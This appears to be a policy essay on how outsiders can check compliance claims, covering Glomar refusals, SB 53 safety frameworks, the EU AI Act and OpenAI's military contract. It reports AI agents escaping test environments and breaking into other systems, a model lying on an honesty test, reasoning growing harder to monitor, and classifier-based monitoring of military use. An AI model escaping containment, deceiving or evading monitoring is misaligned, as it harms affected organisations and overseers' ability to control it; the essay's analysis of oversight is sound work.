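A refusal to confirm or deny that records exist protects a secret only if the agency also uses it when it has no records. If the agency answered "we have no such records" whenever that was true, and refused to answer only when it had some, every refusal would reveal that records exist.

How much an outsider can infer from an agency's refusal to confirm or deny that it has records depends on how consistently the agency also refuses when it has none. Suppose the agency always refuses when it has records, and the outsider starts with a 50% estimate that they exist. If the agency also always refuses when it has none, a refusal leaves that estimate at 50%. If it refuses in only half of those cases, a refusal is twice as likely when records exist, and the estimate rises to 67% by Bayes' rule. If it refuses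 in one in ten of those cases, the estimate rises to 91%.

A correctly used refusal is therefore evidence of neither compliance nor violation, and shouldn't change an outsider's confidence in either. Refusing without a search helps keep the refusal uninformative, because an official who hasn't looked at the file can't let its contents affect the answer. The unravelling argument, that anyone with good evidence would show it, doesn't apply because even an agency with a clean record has a reason not to say so. If it did, its next refusal would reveal that it had something to hide.

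Even if a leak revealed that the records exist, it would often show little about compliance. An agency with files on an AI system may be using it lawfully, and an agency with no files on violations may never have looked for them. The existence of records would be good evidence of a breach only if the request were very narrow, such as one for reports that a named system had broken a named rule.

### The case for these refusals and the evidence of overuse

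The strongest argument for refusing is that an adversary can piece together a secret from many small facts. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), which let the CIA withhold even "superficially innocuous information" if it might help an observer discover an intelligence source or method. The CIA made the same argument in *Connell*, saying that hostile intelligence services continually search for fragments of information about its work.

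Suppose someone asked an intelligence agency twenty separate questions, each about whether it had bought AI software to translate a particular language. Any single answer might look harmless, but together the twenty would show which countries' messages the agency could read in bulk, and the "no" answers would be as useful to an adversary as the "yes" answers. This argument for secrecy has no obvious limit, however, since almost any fact could reveal more when combined with others. A judge who doesn't know the other facts is badly placed to reject it.

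Refusals also protect private people. If a police agency admitted to having an investigative file on someone not publicly known to be under suspicion, the admission alone would harm that person.

It is difficult to find out how often agencies give Glomar responses because official statistics count them as full denials, as Unredacted's *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2014) points out. For *We FOIA’d every federal agency for their ‘Glomar’ responses*, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press tried to count them by sending FOIA requests across the federal government. Nearly 300 agencies and their components provided data, which showed more than 5,000 Glomar responses in the fiscal years 2017 to 2021. The NSA issued over half of them. Outside the NSA, most of the refusals cited law enforcement or personal privacy. The true total is higher, because the FBI denied the request and the CIA had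 not answered it by March 2024.

These figures don't establish overuse, because even an agency that applies the rule properly will refuse many requests about which it has no records. Individual cases are better evidence. In the drone case, the CIA defended its position through the trial court and into the appeal, and didn't concede that it had some relevant records until shortly after it filed its appeal brief. Such cases prove that overuse happens but don't show how often, since few requesters can afford to sue and deferential judges may miss less blatant examples.

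### State secrets and the Reynolds accident report

FOIA governs requests for records. In lawsuits over other matters, the government can withhold evidence under the state secrets privilege, even from a person who says the government injured them. The Supreme Court set out the modern form of the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953).

In 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia. Three of the dead were civilian engineers, and their widows sued for negligence and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying its release would harm national security. The trial judge ordered the government to produce the report for private inspection. When the government wouldn't, the judge ruled for the widows.

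The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without any judge having read the report. It said the head of the department must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege. Judges would decide whether the circumstances justified the claim, but if there was a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, they should not insist on seeing the document, even in private. The widows could question the surviving crew instead. They settled for less than the trial court had awarded.

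The Air Force later declassified the report, and the daughter of one of the engineers came across it in 2000. It described an engine fire and found that the Air Force had not made modifications meant to prevent overheating, but it did not explain how the secret equipment worked. The families went back to court, arguing that the government had deceived the judges. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2005, holding that the original claim could be read as truthful because even the workings of the bomber might have been sensitive in the early Cold War.

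The courts did not find that the government lied, though the case is often told as proof that it did. But the report did contain evidence that would have helped the widows prove negligence, and no judge weighed that evidence against the supposed danger. The security claim was at best debatable, yet it had the same effect as a sound one. If someone injured by a military AI system sued and the government claimed the privilege over the system's test results, the judge might also rule without reading them.

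The state secrets privilege can apply even when a secret is widely known. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), which the D.C. Circuit discusses in *Connell*, a Guantanamo detainee wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors that would have revealed whether the agency had run a detention site in Poland. People had already speculated publicly that it had. The Supreme Court upheld the privilege anyway, because confirmation by the contractors would have been tantamount to confirmation by the CIA.

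### Commercial secrecy

AI companies can keep evidence confidential even after giving it to the government. One FOIA exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court widened it in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for data on individual shops' food stamp revenue. For decades, lower courts had generally required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. For newer requests, FOIA separately requires agencies to reasonably foresee harm from disclosure before they withhold information, though judges have disagreed about how much this adds.

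When an AI developer shares test results with a federal agency, the results can stay secret without much proof that a rival would benefit from them. A company that never publishes its evaluations also has a stronger claim to confidentiality than one that usually does, which gives companies a reason not to publish.

The exemption for commercial secrets restricts what a requester can get from the government, but it doesn't forbid a company to publish its own results. So when a developer says that officials have seen the evidence, an outsider can fairly ask why the developer doesn't release the harmless parts itself. Agencies seldom cite this exemption when refusing to confirm or deny that records exist. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press found it cited only 112 times among the Glomar responses it counted.

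### What the public can see of government AI

An outsider has to know that a system exists before asking about it. American agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses. The 2025 inventories listed about 3,600 uses, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop. None came from the Defense Department or the intelligence community.

*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), exempts both from the inventory. It also exempts AI that any other agency uses as part of a "national security system", a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. The Justice Department reported 314 active uses, according to Government Executive (2026), but that figure leaves out exempt uses, so a reader can't tell how many of those the department has, if any.

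Agencies may also remove a reportable use from the public version if, for example, a FOIA exemption covers it. They must still publish whatever details they safely can, and OMB forbids withholding information out of "a desire to conceal inefficiency, violations of law, or administrative error". That is the right rule, but outsiders can't check an agency's motive for leaving out an entry.

OMB's treatment of waivers is more useful. An agency can waive some of the required safeguards for a particular high-risk use. Even if it keeps that use secret, it must publish how many uses have a waiver and how many safeguards it waived for each. These counts reveal very little to an adversary, but they give the public some indication of how often the normal rules don't apply. The Pentagon must also report waivers for any AI that the underlying policy covers, but intelligence agencies don't have to.

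Even a complete inventory entry is mostly a compliance claim. For each high-impact system in full use, the agency reports whether it has tested the system, assessed its impact and had someone review it independently. The agency chooses its answers from a list and isn't asked to provide the test results or the review.

British departments publish descriptions of individual algorithmic tools under a programme that was still being phased in this February, according to a minister (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for any tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting them. Bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act, including the intelligence agencies, are exempt. The Ministry of Defence is covered, but a department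 publishes no record for a tool whose existence it would neither confirm nor deny. Under the policy, such cases are expected to be rare. Computer Weekly reports that one Ministry of Defence tool with a published record is a writing assistant.

For less sensitive tools, the British policy recommends giving a vaguer description rather than leaving a field blank, and marking any withheld field as exempt, with the reason. Readers can then ask about the missing information, which they couldn't do if the tool had no record at all. The policy also warns departments against using commercial secrecy too broadly, since suppliers to government should expect to be open about tools that affect the public.

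The NSA has given a Glomar response to at least one request for records about its use of AI. In *NSA for Records on the Use of AI Learning in Data Analysis*, Lassiter requested records on how the agency uses AI to analyse data and gather intelligence, including contracts, training data and any policies on ethical use. The NSA refused in a letter dated 20 March 2023. According to Lassiter's appeal, it treated the existence or non-existence of the material as "a currently and properly classified matter". The NSA rejected the appeal and, according to a summary in the published correspondence, said it could "neither confirm nor deny the existence of the requested documents".

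The NSA has good reason to refuse to reveal which algorithms it uses on which data. It has much less reason to conceal whether it has policies on ethical use, since admitting that would barely help adversaries. If the refusal also covered those policies, as Lassiter's account suggests, outsiders couldn't learn even whether the NSA had written rules to comply with. The letter is no evidence either way on whether the NSA followed strict rules overseen by secret surveillance courts.

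A refusal that broad would probably be harder to defend now. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), published in June, announced a presidential memorandum directing the national security agencies to adopt AI faster while "ensuring their responsible use". Under the drone ruling, a president's statements can undermine an agency's refusal, and it would be strange for an intelligence agency to claim that admitting it has any AI records would reveal a secret. Refusals about a particular system would survive, because a general announcement doesn't match a specific request. Public statements about the contract by the company that built the system wouldn't help a requester either, because a supplier can't make an official disclosure for an agency.

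Some of the evidence may not exist by the time anyone asks for it. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* advises agencies that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, as Graham (2026) reported in August in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*. Prompts and outputs can become records if, for instance, officials rely on them to make decisions. Even then, agencies may destroy some of them as soon as they are no longer needed. The guidance concerns record-keeping law and doesn't change FOIA, but a FOIA request can only reach what an agency has kept.

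## Company claims to follow safety rules they wrote themselves

An AI company in California chooses most of the safety rules it later claims to follow. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its own safety framework, and makes it illegal for the developer to violate that framework. To judge whether a company complies, an outsider has to compare its published framework with its conduct, most of which isn't public.

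### How SB 53 works

The act covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

The act requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. The act doesn't set the thresholds or prescribe the safeguards. A company must describe its approach to outside assessment, but it doesn't have to hire an assessor.

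The developer must review the framework every year and may change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This seems to let a developer relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule and tell the public a few weeks later. Nobody has to approve the justification, and Zhu's comparison of framework versions suggests that companies often leave out what changed when they describe their revisions.

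A large developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, which can be part of the system card. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part and what else the company did to follow its framework. The public has no right to see the tests behind the summary.

The developer may redact these documents for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify each redaction. The description is a little like a Vaughn index, but the act gives members of the public no right to dispute it before a judge. The developer decides which redactions are necessary, and its decision stands unless the state challenges it.

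SB 53 bans large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. It also bans all frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban exempts a statement only if it was both reasonable and made in good faith.

This exception covers only statements, and there is no similar exception to the duty to follow the framework. A company that reasonably misread its own framework could therefore be innocent of making a false statement but still owe a penalty for breaking the framework.

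State officials receive some documents that the public doesn't. Large developers send summaries of the risks from using their models internally to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days, and employees can report violations to the attorney general. The state's public records law covers none of these documents. From January 2027 the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year, but outsiders won't be able to use it to determine whether a particular company complied.

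Even the officials mostly see what the developer chose to write. The act gives no office routine power to inspect a company's files or test its models. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but its backers dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues conclude that the state must become better able to evaluate AI and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

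The attorney general can still investigate under other laws, but a company may resist. OpenAI answered subpoenas about its security incidents mainly with public material and redacted messages, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026.

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53's rules for developers, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The act doesn't explain how to count violations if a company leaves the same assessment out of three system cards. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the $1 million cap does little to deter a company like OpenAI, which investors value at $730 billion. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog that made the main allegations against OpenAI, and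 so is not neutral. Comparing the cap to the company's value is fair, but a finding that a company broke its own safety rules might cost it more in lost customers than in fines.

Two other provisions complicate any claim to comply with SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting standards that a developer can follow in place of California's. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between the developer and a federal agency. A company could therefore depart from its framework in some government work and still truthfully claim compliance. If the contract were secret, outsiders would not know that the exception applied.

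### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was an early test of these rules. The safeguards at issue are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed over whether a high cyber rating was enough to trigger them or whether the model also had to have long-range autonomy.

OpenAI called its framework's wording ambiguous, but several people outside the company thought it was clear. Nolan reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion. Gallagher also contrasts the introduction of OpenAI's safety report, which described OpenAI as "activating associated safeguards", with page 29, where the company acknowledged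 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

The public record is enough to settle much of this, because OpenAI's main defence is a claim about what a published text means. Anyone can read that text, and a court could rule on its meaning without seeing any secret documents.

Internal documents would be better evidence of whether OpenAI acted in good faith. The company's reading would look sincere if staff had treated long-range autonomy as a condition before they knew the model's rating, but it would look like an excuse if it first appeared once the safeguards threatened to delay a release. Minutes of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that OpenAI cited in its defence, might show which happened and whether anyone objected.

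Whether the model had long-range autonomy is harder to settle. The Midas Project noted that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This counts against OpenAI's conclusion, but a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind. The results of OpenAI's proxy evaluations would show how close the model came, but they couldn't prove the point either way, because OpenAI admits it has no definitive test.

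### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is now its official framework under SB 53. The company kept the older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to severe risks, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". A company that divides its commitments this way may not be breaking its SB 53 framework if it breaks a promise found only in the voluntary document. It could still violate the act by misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

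The new framework covers four kinds of risk:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do. In cyber offence, a Tier 1 model offers about as much as public resources do, or helps with known methods of attack. Without human help, a Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack.

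In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. A spokesperson again said the company was "confident" in its compliance. OpenAI added that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

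Anyone can check that the tiers are missing by reading the system cards. Whether their absence breaks the law depends on what OpenAI promised. Forlini describes a commitment to give each new model a tier in all four categories, but OpenAI's wording is looser. The company wrote that it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers", and that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. It did not expressly promise to publish each model's tier.

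The framework doesn't define any tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is the weakest part of the allegation, because OpenAI could hardly have published a tier it hadn't defined.

Readers can nearly work out the missing tier for cyber offence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework because, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This nearly matches the definition of Tier 3. OpenAI's reply that the older framework remains the foundation therefore makes sense for cyber offence, since the older rating gives almost the same information.

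The reply is much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. SB 53 counts a model's evasion of its developer's control as a source of catastrophic risk when it could lead to mass casualties or enormous damage. The transparency report must summarise any assessments of such risks that the company made under its framework, and their results. OpenAI wrote in May that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it did so for Astra, the law required it to publish a summary of the result; if not, it appears to have departed from its own framework.

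OpenAI's best answer is probably that the system card contains such a summary under another name. In the card, OpenAI reported that Astra was much less likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls. SB 53 requires a summary of results but doesn't explicitly require a tier, so this argument might succeed in court.

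Comparing Astra with Sol shows that Astra behaved better in those tests, but readers also need to know how dangerous each model is. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), the card also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. The framework separates its loss-of-control tiers partly by a model's ability to evade monitoring. A model that is harder to monitor can't necessarily evade monitoring reliably, and if OpenAI had published Astra's tier, readers would know what it had concluded about this.

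Only OpenAI's internal files could show whether it assigned tiers before each release, which tiers it assigned, and why it left them out. If dated records contain the tiers, the dispute is about whether OpenAI had to publish them. If no such records exist, OpenAI may have skipped part of the process it had publicly described. Its statement that it is confident in its compliance is consistent with both possibilities.

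Outsiders can check some allegations with much less inside evidence. The Midas Project also argued that SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, may have broken California law by failing to publish transparency documents, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. An outsider can check whether a document is on a company's website. The company could still argue that the law doesn't cover the model, which might depend on how much computing power the company used to train it.

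### What European and New York law add

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more ways to check. Martino Lena explains that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. For an evaluation, the Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

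The Commission could ask OpenAI which risk tier it gave Astra and test the model to see whether the answer was plausible. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53.

The European public may learn little from such an inquiry. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to keep the information it obtains confidential, including trade secrets and source code, and to protect public and national security interests. The Commission can announce a violation or a fine without publishing the evidence, and the announcement would be strong evidence of a violation because the officials had access to the underlying information. But if it announces nothing, an outsider can't tell whether the Commission examined the evidence and was satisfied or never asked for it.

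OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to Euronews. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, but as of early December it had not announced any. Some lawyers argue that the act does not cover such testing because it exempts research. If they are right, a company could let a model escape during testing and still truthfully claim to comply with the act.

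Europe also relies heavily on companies' own definitions. Providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, which, according to Martino Lena, creates a presumption that they comply with their main duties. The code identifies the stages of development at which a company must disclose information, but largely lets the company decide what information is relevant. OpenAI also uses its May framework in Europe, as the public summary of a fuller safety framework under the code.

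Martino Lena gives OpenAI's scoring of Astra's refusals as an example of such a decision. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a capability test could mean that the model was either unable or unwilling to do the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which risks overstating the danger but avoids missing a real one. This is a sensible choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. Another company could make the opposite choice, report a lower score for an equally capable model and still satisfy the code.

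Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which developers must make such judgments, so that their choices can be compared. Companies would be free to decide as they liked but would have to explain what they decided at each point and why. Hungary has proposed going further by putting EU safety teams inside the companies.

New York's RAISE Act is closer to California's law. It requires frontier AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, as Gallagher notes, so the wording of a company's own promises matters there too.

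### Do self-written rules reward vague promises?

Making it illegal for companies to break their promises gives them a reason to promise less. xAI, then the developer of the Grok models, wrote one of the few rules that outsiders could check against a single number. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

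SB 53 was not yet in force. Today such a definite rule would be among the easiest to enforce, so a cautious lawyer would advise against writing it. A promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards carries far less legal risk, because the company can usually argue that whatever it did was appropriate.

Anthropic's conduct gives the objection some support. The company endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the act took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The more detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy. In February 2026, Anthropic removed that policy's central commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

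OpenAI similarly has a voluntary framework and a legally binding one that contains weaker promises. Differences in definitions and scope explain why a company might want two documents, but not why the binding one should promise less. A document written for regulators has to use the legal definitions, while OpenAI notes that its voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the amount of computing power used in training.

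Strict rules can also distort the tests that trigger them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding a model dangerous could force a ruinous delay while competitors kept building. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result, but the same pressure exists wherever a company decides whether its own model has reached the threshold for stricter rules. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, OpenAI's finding that the model lacked long-range autonomy meant that the company didn't have to apply the extra safeguards.

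The case for letting companies write the rules is that nobody else yet knows how to write good ones. Singer and colleagues write that regulating early may entrench ineffective policies, while regulating late may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws while leaving the methods to the companies, which hold much of the expertise. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards.

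After finishing their work on *Trust but Verify*, some contributors joined organisations with a stake in the law. Ball, who was on its advisory group, now works at OpenAI. One of its writers has moved to Anthropic and another to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. The paper's argument doesn't depend on who employs them.

Self-written rules can also be enforced, at least when they are specific. The Midas Project could complain about missing risk tiers only because OpenAI had published a framework that contained them. Even a loosely worded promise can give people grounds to question a company. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning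 test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The suspicion is reasonable, but only Google's records could confirm it.

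Companies do have the incentives described in the objection, and a threshold fixed by law could soon be out of date, as noted in the reply. But a legislature could forbid vague thresholds without choosing the thresholds itself. It could require each company to name in its framework the test, the result that triggers a safeguard and the person who decides, and to publish the outcome for every model. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to publish Astra's tier for loss of control or explain why it had none. It would also have had to state before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex whether autonomy was a condition for the extra safeguards.

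A company could still satisfy this requirement with thresholds so high that no model would reach them. Gallagher would prefer that someone else write the standards, as in American accounting, where a private nonprofit board sets the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed that governments set the safety outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. No such body exists for AI. Until one does, even an honest auditor would have to measure a company against its own promises. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework because the framework is so easy to satisfy.

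## Military claims that AI is used lawfully

When a company sells AI to a military, compliance depends mostly on the military, which keeps much of what it does secret. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on classified networks of the US Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, quotes parts of the contract and names uses that OpenAI is "confident" cannot happen, which is a compliance claim about the military's future conduct.

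### The red lines and the contract

OpenAI named three "red lines" that rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, which score citizens on their behaviour.

The contract begins by stating that the Department "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes", as long as the use also fits operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. Narrower terms restrict particular uses, mostly by referring to existing law and policy. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional language on domestic surveillance, which covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data the government buys.

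The published terms don't quite match the red lines:

| OpenAI's red line | Closest published term | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals | Covers surveillance on any scale, but only if it is intentional |
| No directing autonomous weapons | No independently directing them where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control | No ban where those rules don't require human control |
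| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | No ban where no rule requires approval |

The quoted terms on weapons and automated decisions add little to what other rules already forbid. The surveillance terms go further, because they ban some uses of bought data that government lawyers might consider legal.

OpenAI also reported that the Department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This may be the easiest limit to check, since a supplier can find out which organisations have accounts more easily than why their staff ask a question. But the promise doesn't appear in the contract language OpenAI quoted, so an outsider can't tell whether it binds the Department.

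OpenAI described three layers of enforcement on top of existing law. The contract lets OpenAI terminate if the Department breaks the terms. OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" of its own safeguards, and does not install them on devices such as drones. It also has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop", which could mean that they review flagged requests, or only that they attend a weekly meeting.

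### Whether OpenAI can verify its red lines

OpenAI says this architecture lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers, which here are programs that sort requests or answers by whether they look forbidden.

OpenAI accepted looser promises from the Department than its rival Anthropic had, but if the arrangement works as described, OpenAI can see more than Anthropic could. Anthropic had supplied the Department with special versions of its Claude models, called Claude Gov, under a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes that policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts or enforce the policy technically. A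 monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, so it had almost no means of checking whether the Department complied.

A classifier can't verify that a model is used within red lines. Suppose an analyst asks a model to match a list of phone locations to names. The request doesn't show whether the phones belong to Americans, whether the agency bought the data or got a warrant, or what the analyst will do with the answer. Each of those facts could decide whether the request crosses a red line. Mass surveillance may also consist of thousands of requests that each look routine.

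The volume of requests is another problem. Suppose the Department sends a million requests, of which 100 cross a red line. A classifier that catches 90% of those, and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, raises about 1,090 alerts. Someone with a clearance has to read them all to find the 90 real breaches, and the classifier misses the other ten. These figures are invented, but a million requests may not be many for an organisation of this size. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) cites the Department's technology chief as saying that 1.5 million personnel were using commercial AI tools on its general platform by June.

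The word "independently" is also doubtful, because the government decides who gets a clearance and secrecy rules limit what OpenAI's staff can take off a classified network. OpenAI's account leaves out whether those staff may read the prompts, who receives the classifiers' alerts, and whether the Department can overrule a block. Answering these questions would reveal very little about any military operation, so security is a poor reason to omit the answers.

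The most important question is whether the Department can overrule a block by OpenAI's safety stack. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the stack, but also that the Department may use the system for all lawful purposes. The published terms don't settle who decides when the stack blocks a use that the Department considers lawful. If the Department decides, the safeguards add little to its own judgment of what is legal. If OpenAI decides, the Department has accepted something close to the supplier's veto that it refused to accept from Anthropic.

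### Who would see a breach

The targets of domestic surveillance would be among the last to know about it. The analysts doing it would know what data they had but might believe their work was legal. OpenAI's classifiers might flag the requests, and its cleared staff could then ask questions, but they would probably depend on the Department for answers.

OpenAI's argument about autonomous weapons relies heavily on its models running in the cloud. It says a fully autonomous weapon needs a model running on the device itself, which the contract doesn't cover. This is reasonable for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its signal, but less convincing for a weapon with a reliable data link, which could in principle receive targets from a model on a distant server. The military unit would know whether a person had chosen the target. People on the ground would see only the strike, and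 OpenAI might see the model's answer without knowing what happened between it and the strike.

A high-stakes automated decision is different because the person affected often learns the result. Someone might lose a security clearance, for example, without finding out that a model had recommended revoking it. OpenAI could see the recommendation but not whether the official who approved it had studied the file or just clicked a button, and the official's superiors might not know either.

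A cleared OpenAI employee who noticed any of these breaches could raise it with cleared colleagues, the Department, or the officials and legislators who oversee classified work. Telling the public could be a crime. If a journalist asked about the breach, the Department might refuse to confirm or deny it.

OpenAI wrote only that it "could terminate" the contract if the Department broke the terms, as with any other contract, and that it doesn't expect this to happen. It did not promise to terminate, or to tell Congress or the public about a breach. Termination would cost OpenAI revenue, and the Department's treatment of Anthropic gives any supplier reason to fear something worse than a lost contract. This makes OpenAI's threat to leave less credible, though it doesn't show that OpenAI would tolerate a breach.

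### What the public can verify

Even if OpenAI could detect every breach, the public would only have OpenAI's word that there had been none. OpenAI is a paid supplier, and its reputation depends on whether breaches occurred. Outsiders who hear of no breach can't tell whether there was none, or whether one occurred that nobody noticed or is allowed to discuss.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the Department will cross a red line this year. Suppose also that OpenAI would detect half of such breaches and that the public would hear about one in five of those detected. By Bayes' rule, a year in which the public hears of no breach should lower the outsider's estimate only from 10% to about 9%. If OpenAI detected every breach but the public still heard about only one in five, the estimate would fall to about 8%. If OpenAI detected 90% of breaches and the public heard about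 90% of those, it would fall to about 2%.

Better classifiers therefore do little for the public unless someone can report what they find. OpenAI could publish a yearly count of alerts, blocks and disputes with the Department, just as civilian agencies must publish counts of waived safeguards. A count wouldn't prove compliance, but if a supplier reported no disputes after many millions of requests, the public would have reason to ask how carefully it was checking.

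### Why "lawful" is an unstable standard

A claim that the military uses AI lawfully can be hard to judge even for someone who knows exactly what the military did, because people disagree about the law, including the law on buying data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location history from the phone company. It did not decide whether an agency may buy similar data from a commercial broker without a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Department, told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought. Many privacy advocates think the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, should cover such purchases.

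OpenAI's March language avoids much of this problem by naming bought data. But it opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer might argue that the ban goes no further than the law. That reading looks weak because it would make the sentence about bought data redundant.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a larger gap. Suppose a military unit buys the locations of every phone in a border region to find foreign smugglers, and the data includes 50,000 Americans. The unit could say it was deliberately tracking only the smugglers. The ban also does not protect most foreign students and visitors in the United States, because in surveillance law "U.S. persons" broadly means citizens and permanent residents.

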